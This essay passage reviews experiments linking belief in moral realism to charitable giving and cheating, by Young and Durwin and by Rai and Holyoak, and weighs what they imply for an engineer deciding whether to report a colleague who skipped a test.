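People might follow a reporting norm more faithfully if they believed in moral truth, even if the norm can work without it. Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested a similar idea on 138 people who stopped to talk to a charity canvasser near subway stations in greater Boston. Before asking for money, the canvasser asked some of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong" wherever a person comes from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked a third group neither question.

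People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group. The canvasser was one of the researchers and knew the hypothesis, which could have affected how persuasively he asked. Young and Durwin say that canvassers who didn't know it got the same basic pattern.

They then asked people online how much of $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice, and analysed 191 answers. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one and $6.17 after a neutral one. Nobody had to give anything. The result also differs from the street result, where the question affected whether people donated at all. Online, about 80% of the realist group said they would give something, compared with about 90% of each of the other groups, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The realist group's higher average came largely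 from people who offered the full $20.

These experiments also may not have changed anyone's beliefs. Nearly everyone agreed with the statement they were given, even though some of the statements seem to contradict each other. The questions may only have brought one idea to mind for a few minutes. Young and Durwin suggest that earlier experiments with moral reminders might have worked the same way, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result of the best known one, on the Ten Commandments. No independent replication of Young and Durwin's own study seems to have appeared.

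Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak (2013) ran two experiments with similar results in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior*. In the first, participants who read an argument for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a raffle than those who read an argument for absolute moral standards or read neither argument. In the second, participants who read a relativist definition of morality were more willing to commit petty theft.

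In both papers, realism is linked to better behaviour than relativism, but the results differ on which idea has the effect. In Young and Durwin's experiments, realism made people more generous than the control group, while antirealism made no difference. In Rai and Holyoak's, relativism made people behave worse than the control group. Perhaps these ideas affect charitable giving and cheating differently, or perhaps one or both results are flukes.

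We can learn little from either paper about reporting a colleague. Young and Durwin limited their hypothesis to cases where the right thing to do is fairly clear, such as helping poor children. An engineer who sees a friend skip a test may feel she owes something to both him and the public. If she comes to believe more firmly in moral truth, she might report him, or decide that betraying a friend is objectively wrong.

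Most staff probably don't hold one consistent view on whether morality is objective. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) summarises research showing that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative, and that recent studies find the relative answer more often. Surveys reported in *Moral progress, knowledge and error* found that people don't predominantly believe in objective moral knowledge or error. A developer whose reporting system depended on staff being moral realists would have trouble finding enough of them.

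The way people talk about morality may also affect how colleagues receive a report. In Moss and colleagues' experiments, participants saw objectivists as more morally serious but less tolerant and less empathetic than relativists, although these judgements varied with the issue and whether the participant agreed. An engineer who calls a launch simply evil might therefore impress people who share her view but irritate the manager she needs to persuade, so she would probably do better to show him the monitoring results.

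Whether moral realism is true is a separate question from whether believing it is useful. If engineers ran more tests because they thought a ghost was reading the logs, the company would have better test records but no evidence of a ghost. Similarly, neither larger donations nor a failed experiment would show whether moral facts exist.

Some philosophers argue for realism on the grounds that morality seems objective to ordinary people, which gives us some initial reason to think that it is. Pölzler (2016) describes this argument in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*. But a rise in donations doesn't show how morality seems to people. Hopster, in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, points out that even research on what ordinary people believe doesn't directly address the traditional philosophical questions.

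Moral realism wouldn't settle many disputes inside a company even if it were true. The engineer who thinks a design is too dangerous and the executive who approved it can both claim that the moral facts support them. An investigator can't look those facts up and still has to ask what each of them knew and whether the monitors work.
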